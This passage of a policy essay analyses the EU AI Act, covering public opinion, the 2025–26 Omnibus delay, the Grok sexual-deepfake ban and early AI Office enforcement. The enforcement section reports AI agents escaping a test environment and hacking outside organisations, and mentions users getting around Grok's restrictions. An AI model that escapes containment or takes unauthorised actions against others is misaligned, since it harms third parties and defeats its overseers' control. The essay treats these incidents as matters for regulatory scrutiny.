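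This argument has some gaps. The careful-management series has no reading between 2017 and 2024, so support could have risen after ChatGPT's release and fallen again, although 88% left little room for a rise. A bigger problem is that how strongly people feel about an issue, and how important they rank it, can change while the size of the majority stays the same. The ranking can change within months. The share of people who named the Middle East as a leading issue for the EU rose from 9% in autumn 2025 to 25% the following spring, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. If concern about AI jumped in a similar way in early 2023, a survey with no AI item on its list would not have shown it. Such a jump might help explain why Parliament took a tougher line on general-purpose models that June.

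It could not explain the 2021 proposal, or the high-risk rules that governments had agreed on by December 2022. Fewer than a third of the people surveyed in June 2021 had heard of the proposal. There was broad approval for regulating AI, but there is no sign of strong demand for this law. The polling is therefore consistent with the claim that officials and experts set the agenda, at least for the core of the Act.

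Broad approval may still have mattered even if it didn't vary, because politicians might have dropped the Act if most voters had opposed it. Political scientists use the term "permissive consensus" for public support that is wide but inattentive and leaves leaders free to act. This is a plausible description of support for the AI Act, but it is hard to test. A good test would need a country where most people opposed regulating AI, and YouGov found none among the seven it surveyed.

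The Commission also used public approval to defend its plans. In March 2020, two weeks after the White Paper, it published a large survey on digital life together with the AI results from November. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called the findings "a strong signal" that people saw the EU's digital strategy as "the right way to go". The interviews for the 2020 results took place in November and December 2019, before the White Paper but after von der Leyen had promised legislation on AI. The Commission similarly used its 2026 survey to show public backing for a digital programme already under way. Its statements are good evidence that it used polls to justify its policies, but not that polls shaped the 2021 proposal.

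A permissive public can let politicians weaken a law as easily as pass one. The Brussels Times noted that the 2026 survey, in which 80% favoured careful regulation, came out a day after Parliament approved the delay to the high-risk rules.

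## The delay of 2025 and 2026, and what scandal and incidents changed

Worries about competition with the United States and China helped to produce the AI Act and later to delay part of it. In September 2024, a month after the Act came into force, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe was falling behind in advanced technology and that its rules, including the AI Act, burdened young companies. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, treats this report and a similar one by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, as the starting point of a new economic policy.

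Party politics also favoured loosening the Act. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), many leaders in von der Leyen's own centre-right party thought the laws of her first term had gone too far. In her second term the Commission set out to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The new term opened a policy window for loosening the AI Act, as the start of the previous term in 2019 had done for the Act itself.

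### From refusing a pause to proposing one

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Von der Leyen announced a plan there to raise €200 billion for investment in AI. In the same week, the Commission said it would drop a proposed directive on liability for damage caused by AI. The US government later threatened high tariffs over EU digital rules. PISM notes that Europeans also feared losing American military protection at the time.

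European companies wanted a delay too. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral AI, published a letter asking for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson replied the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

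The Commission was less firm in refusing to delay the high-risk rules, which were still a year away. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, opposed a delay but stressed that technical standards had to be ready and national authorities in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. Neither condition was met in time. In September Draghi called for a pause to the high-risk rules. On 19 November 2025, less than five months after ruling out a delay, the Commission proposed to postpone them.

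### What the AI Omnibus changed

The proposal became the AI Omnibus, the first law to amend the AI Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces how the main provisions changed during the negotiations.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Tied to a Commission decision that standards were ready, with a latest date | Fixed dates |
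| Staff training in AI | No duty on companies | A softer duty on companies |
| Registering systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules | No longer required | Still required |
| Using sensitive personal data to correct bias | Allowed where necessary | Allowed where strictly necessary |
| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act | Mostly moves to the machinery law |
| Sexual deepfakes | No ban | Ban |

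The start date for duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV screeners, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products moved back a year, to 2 August 2028.

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, after nine hours of talks. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. When Parliament passed the original Act, 46 members voted against and 49 abstained, so votes against grew only slightly while abstentions more than tripled. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

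In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, its two lead negotiators described the result differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, spoke of "pressing the pause button", while Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, stressed that the Act's structure remained in place.

McNamara's description is mostly accurate. The Act keeps its four levels of risk, its existing bans and its high-risk list, although a narrower definition of a safety component will take some products off the list. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models began the same day, as planned. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

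The delay will have some permanent effects, however. A company that lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes that design. A firm that starts selling a CV screener to private employers in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from the first sale.

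### The case for delay and the case against it

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires a CV screener to be accurate, for example, but does not specify how to measure its accuracy. European standards bodies write those details at the Commission's request, and a company that follows the standards can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission had originally asked for them by spring 2025. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* explains that without the Omnibus, the duties would have taken effect before the standards and support tools were available.

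This is a good argument for some delay, but it does not justify everything in the Commission's proposal. For instance, late standards are no reason to drop the requirement that companies register the systems they consider exempt. The fixed dates also weaken the link between the delay and the standards, because companies will get the extra time even if the standards arrive early. If the standards arrive after December 2027, the same problem will return.

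Supporters of lighter rules also argued that the Act duplicated existing law. A manufacturer of industrial machines with AI safety parts would have had to follow both the machinery law and the AI Act. Germany pressed hard for an exemption, and Kokalari said that many European companies had complained. Parliament wanted to move 12 product laws out of the Act's direct reach, but the Council accepted only machinery. The Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. That text will determine whether machinery makers have lighter duties or just a single set of them.

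The Commission estimated that its whole digital package, which also covered data protection and cybersecurity, would save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Jacques Delors Centre objects that this estimate ignored costs. Dropping the registration duty, for example, would have saved €100 per company and only €148,500 a year in total, while making it harder for authorities to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 had also spent money on compliance earlier than necessary.

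The Commission published a full impact assessment for the original Act but not for these changes. It argued that they were so targeted and technical that there were no real alternatives to compare. That argument is hard to accept for the delay, because officials could have compared delays of different lengths and estimated the risk to people judged by high-risk systems in the meantime. The EU's Court of Justice does not always require a formal assessment, but lawmakers must have enough information to judge whether a measure is proportionate. The omission therefore leaves the law more open to challenge but does not prove it unlawful.

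Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026), two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, found that many of the package's proposals matched the published positions of large technology companies. They also found that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in Brussels had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. Amnesty International's *EU* statement, issued jointly with several digital rights groups, urged lawmakers to reject the deal, partly because it would encourage more such lobbying.

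The matches show that the companies got much of what they wanted, but not that lobbying was the reason. European manufacturers and the German government wanted some of the same changes, and the standards really were late. PISM goes further than the campaigners and says that the EU adopted the package under pressure from the US and American technology companies. If that pressure had been decisive, the EU would probably have weakened the rules for general-purpose models, which bind American developers more than anyone else, but it left them almost unchanged. American pressure probably made a delay easier to propose, but European economic worries and late standards explain more of what the EU postponed.

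### The Grok scandal and the ban on sexual deepfakes

The same law contains a ban on non-consensual intimate deepfakes made with AI, which nobody had planned when the Commission proposed the law. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexual images of real women and girls. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, estimated that users created at least 6,700 such images between 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*.

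The scandal fits the definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release does. It was sudden, it harmed an identifiable group, and the public and politicians learned of it at the same time. It also clearly affected the law. Spain proposed a ban in January, according to its government's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (La Moncloa, 2026). France backed the proposal, and Germany and Slovakia joined France and Spain in threatening to block the Omnibus unless it included a ban. The Council added the ban to its position on 10 March. A day later, Parliament's political groups agreed to do the same, and the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of making such images.

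The ban was part of the deal of 7 May, about four months after Spain proposed it, and companies had to comply by 2 December 2026. The original Act took almost 32 months to go from proposal to deal, and its first bans applied almost 14 months after that. On these figures, a scandal seems to make lawmaking several times faster.

The comparison is unfair to the original Act, because the ban passed quickly largely as part of the Omnibus, a bill already in progress. Without an open bill, Spain would first have had to persuade the Commission to propose one. The Omnibus also had a deadline, since the high-risk duties would otherwise start on 2 August. No scandal prompted the delay to those duties, yet it was in the same bill and became law on the same day as the ban.

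The ban was also much narrower than the Act. It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate depictions of identifiable people who have not consented. A developer breaks it by designing a system to produce such material, or by leaving out reasonable safeguards when such material is a foreseeable result. A user breaks it only by using a system to make such material. Negotiators could agree on the ban without deciding how to regulate AI in hiring, policing or medicine.

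Hardly anyone was willing to defend the practice, either. Even xAI had restricted the feature under pressure, although AI Forensics found ways around the restrictions. The dispute over machinery in the same negotiations, where manufacturers and a large government had money at stake, was far harder to settle.

The evidence that the scandal changed the law's content is stronger than the evidence that it changed the speed of legislation. Apps that undress women in photographs had existed since at least 2019, but the legislators who wrote the original Act chose to require labels on deepfakes rather than ban this use. The Commission's review of the list of bans had missed its August 2025 deadline. Officials and experts had several chances to deal with the problem but acted only after the scandal. The ban would probably have come later without Grok, if at all.

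### Enforcement after the incidents of 2026

AI safety incidents came too late to influence the Omnibus, but shortly before enforcement began. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that both companies had told the Commission before going public.

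The Commission's enforcement powers began three days after Anthropic's disclosure. The date had been in the Act since 2024, so the incidents did not trigger enforcement, but they gave the AI Office an obvious first subject. The Office opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and the Commission's rules for formal proceedings took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

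On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Supervision had been very cooperative until then, according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

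In October the AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. Virkkunen said that month that the Office's requests to the most advanced developers concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether developers test models in environments the models cannot escape. The Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss losses of control.

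It is uncertain whether the Act covers the two incidents. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers have argued that this puts them outside the AI Office's authority. Legislators meant the exclusion to protect research, as Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25* page shows, and were probably not thinking of tests that could damage other companies' computers.

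There are two ways around the exclusion. First, it covers only the period before release, so it may not apply if a company was testing a model that it already sold. Second, some of the Act's duties extend to development. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The European Commission explains that the duty to notify it also starts once a provider knows it is developing a model with such risks. It would be odd to require companies to manage the risks of development and then ignore a failure to do so.

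A model that a company uses only internally is a harder case. Under the interpretation on Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* page, the exclusion ends with any deployment, including an internal one. But the clause that brings general-purpose models under the Act mentions only placing them on the market, so a developer could argue that the Act does not cover purely internal use.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had opened no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, and thought the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment even though they happened during internal research. If the Commission opens proceedings on that basis,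 it will have to defend this reading of the Act, possibly in court.

The AI Office may also be too small for the task. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Commission announced another 38 people at the end of July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*), but in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40. That unit has to check the work of developers with far more researchers and computing power, though it can call on outside experts.

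Some of the criticism has come from von der Leyen's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission worked too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises his remarks and the New York Times's finding that the Commission had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly and feared the economic cost if other countries did not follow.

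So far, the hacking incidents have led to questions under the existing law but no new law. They are less than five months old, and Birkland looks for the effects of such events over two years. Unlike the Grok scandal, they also came just after an amending bill had closed, and stricter rules on testing would face opposition from some of the world's richest companies. A few members of Parliament have proposed adding rules on liability for AI damage, which were the subject of the directive the Commission abandoned in the week of the Paris summit.
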